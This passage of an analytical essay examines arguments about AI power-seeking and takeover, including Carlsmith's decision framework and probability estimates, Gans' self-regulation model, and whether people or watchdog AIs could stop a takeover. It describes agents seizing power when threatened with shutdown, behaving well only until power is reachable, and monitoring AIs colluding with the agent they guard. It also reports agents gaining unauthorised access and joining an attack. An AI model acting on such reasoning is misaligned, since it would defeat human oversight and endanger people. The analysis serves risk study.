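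Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that people, himself included, often left this step too vague. An AI with some reason to seek power would try to seize it only if its best plan for doing so were better, by its own standards, than its best plan for cooperating. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that the AI must see some realistic chance of success.

In a simplified version of his framework, an agent has a reason to try if

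*qS* + (1 − *q*)*F* − *I* > *C*,

where *q* is its chance of success, and *S* and *F* are what success and failure are worth to it. *I* is how much it minds the things it would have to do along the way, such as lying or hurting people, and *C* is what it gets by cooperating. The table uses invented figures in millions of clicks, with success worth 1,000 and failure worth nothing.

| The agent's situation | *C* | *I* | It should try if its chance of success is above |
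|---|---|---|---|
| It has an ordinary job | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| The company gives it more rewarding work | 300 | 0 | 30% |
| It also minds lying and hurting people | 300 | 200 | 50% |
| The company is about to switch it off for good | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Rewarding work and a dislike of lying are both imperfect protections, but together they raise the chance of success the agent needs before it will act from 10 to 50 per cent. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong. The last row shows a danger of relying on shutdown alone. An agent with nothing to lose and no scruples has a reason to try even a plan that is unlikely to succeed.

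People's modest ambitions are weak evidence about what an AI would do if power were easy to get. As Carlsmith pointed out in 2021, it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Much of the older writing about AI risk assumes that an AI could gain power that easily because it would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. If an AI could take over by many methods with almost no risk, it could ignore the consequences of failure and choose a method it didn't mind. Even a slight benefit from ruling the world would then be enough reason to take over. This agrees with Tarsney's result that the instrumental convergence thesis is most predictive when near-absolute power is within reach.

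Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI improved very quickly. But it would enter a world that already contained many slightly weaker AI systems, some of them working to keep it under control. He considers the case for expecting a takeover much less clear if the agent lacks the advantage, because an attempt could fail and failure would have consequences. Zador's point about retaliation is important in that situation.

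### Would anyone build an agent like that?

Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, argues that a harmless goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise. He discusses, for example, a machine whose sole aim is to keep a button pressed, and which uses up another star to make this very slightly more certain. He replies that nobody has an economic reason to build such a machine, since the return would be terrible. Even the owner of a paperclip factory wants a profit and wouldn't want to flood the market.

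This is a good objection to stories in which the machine's owners seem to have no budget, but it is weaker for a company that earns money from each click and would always like more of them. The agent may also calculate the return differently from its owner. If it counts only clicks, it loses nothing by taking somebody else's servers unless their owner fights back. Companies also have an economic reason to build agents that pursue long-term aims and find new solutions, because such agents could run a business. Those abilities could come with a dangerous goal that the companies never wanted.

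Crawford and Carlsmith also disagree about an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned rewards only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith sees this as a rudimentary case of discovering that resources are useful. Crawford considers it weak evidence at best, because the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them to climb over walls.

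Both descriptions fit what happened. The agents sought control of the ramps only as a means of winning, as instrumental convergence predicts, and they did so only when it helped. Their behavior gives little support to the claim that a narrow goal could end in catastrophe, because the ramps were useful for this one game and the hiders had no use for anything outside it. Crawford allows that a more intelligent agent might have thought further ahead.

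He concluded in 2023 that there was plenty of evidence of AI systems exploiting faulty objectives, but no strong evidence of them seeking power. The agents that gained unauthorised access to computers in 2026 weaken that conclusion somewhat, but access to a few systems is very different from power over humanity.

### Would an AI have its own control problem?

The economist Joshua Gans offers a different reason for optimism in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his starting model, an economic "jungle", anyone can take everything that belongs to anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything. But a new AI starts with no power and must spend resources to gain it, so it keeps gaining power only while the extra power brings in more resources than it takes to acquire.

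Suppose there are five groups of people, each with 10 units of resources. Overpowering them, from weakest to strongest, requires 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 units. The AI uses 20 units to take 40 from the four weakest groups. It then stops, because overpowering the strongest group would use 12 units and gain only 10. If a new weapon reduced that 12 to 9, the AI would take everything. It also needs 2 units to get started, which it might earn by trading with people. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people can't join forces.

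Gans then asks how the AI would gain its power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one whose goal is to gain power. If a click agent built such an AI, the new AI would become stronger than the click agent. It would not be pursuing clicks, so it would take the click agent's resources along with everyone else's. The click agent would in effect face the same control problem that people face with AI, and if it were intelligent enough to foresee this, it would not switch the new AI on.

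In *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans (2018) accepts that the argument may fail if an AI can improve itself, or is perfectly confident that it can control what it builds. An AI might also build a stronger one with the same goal. In Carlsmith's example, a paperclip maximiser called Bob builds another called Fred, and their goals don't conflict as long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips. An agent that can copy its own program may find it easier to pass on its goal than people do, although changing the copy to make it more capable could still alter the goal. An AI could also gain power without building another AI, for example by hiring people or buying companies.

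The argument also assumes that an AI would be more careful than people, who keep building more capable AI systems without having solved how to control them. An agent that expected people to shut it down tomorrow might take the same risk. An agent that has to build something stronger than itself does risk losing control of it, but that is only one of the risks it would weigh. Gans thinks the greater danger is that a person will give an AI the goal of acquiring power, and that the AI will succeed.

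### Would people stop it in time?

Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI seeking power would get it. Developing new technology, for example, can require laboratories, workers and slow experiments. He thinks people might see increasingly serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and still contain each one. A bad enough failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. People have held back from technologies before, using less nuclear power in some countries because of accidents and avoiding human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

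These corrections could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, or if careful companies lost business to reckless ones. There might also be little warning because, as Bostrom pointed out, an agent may behave well only while that serves its goal. It might seek power only after other failures had weakened the people who could have stopped it.

Other AI systems could help by testing a dangerous agent, watching it and improving computer security. But people would then depend on those systems. Carlsmith notes that they might join forces with the agent they were guarding, or might each stop working for people and act on their own. The first possibility is hard to dismiss after the attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined.

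### Putting numbers on the argument

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave rough probabilities for six premises about the world by 2070. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the middle column assumes that all the premises above it are true.

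| Premise | Probability | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
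| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His overall estimate was therefore about 5 per cent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He described the figures as unstable personal judgements. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

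The estimate partly reflects doubts about whether people will be able to build APS systems and whether they will want to. If both are assumed, the other 2021 figures give a chance of about 10 per cent. That figure covers all APS systems together, whatever their goals, so the chance that any particular click agent causes a catastrophe must be much lower. But if companies run millions of agents, even a very small risk from each could add up.

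Carlsmith also warns that his method could underestimate the risk. People are often reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises were false. But he notes that most of the people he discussed these questions with were already worried about AI, which may have influenced him in the other direction.

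### Harm without a takeover

These figures leave out catastrophes in which no AI seeks power. Russell used Facebook to argue that even a system that isn't very clever can do damage if it reaches billions of people. Such a system needs a large audience and owners who keep it running, but it doesn't need long plans, hacking skills or any way to defeat an army.

Small harms to billions of people add up. If a system cost three billion people $10 each every year, the losses would total $30 billion a year and take more than 33 years to reach the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. At $350 each, they would pass $1 trillion in the first year. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion.

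Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. Even $1 trillion of damage would not normally meet this definition, because people can recover from very large financial losses. A company can also change a bad objective, as LeCun said Facebook had done.

The harm could become permanent if it destroyed people's ability or desire to correct it. Suppose a recommender gradually led most of the world to want whatever it recommended and to distrust anyone who criticised it. People could still switch it off, but they would no longer want to, so humanity might have lost control of its future even though no machine had tried to take control.

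An AI that pursues clicks could cause a catastrophe by influencing people, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for ordinary harms such as scams. Simulated recommenders have changed their users' tastes when this brought in more clicks, but an experiment with real users of Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on political hostility within three months. To cause permanent harm, a system would have to influence nearly everyone, including each new generation, despite what they learn from their families, schools and rival platforms. Three months is too short to rule out such influence, but nobody has shown that it is happening.

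Systems built to win clicks could more plausibly contribute to a catastrophe by making it harder to stop some other AI. Carlsmith lists spreading confusion and mistrust, and weakening institutions, among the ways an AI might deliberately gain power over people. If click-winning systems had already done some of this by accident, governments and companies would find it harder to agree that the other AI was dangerous and to act together against it.
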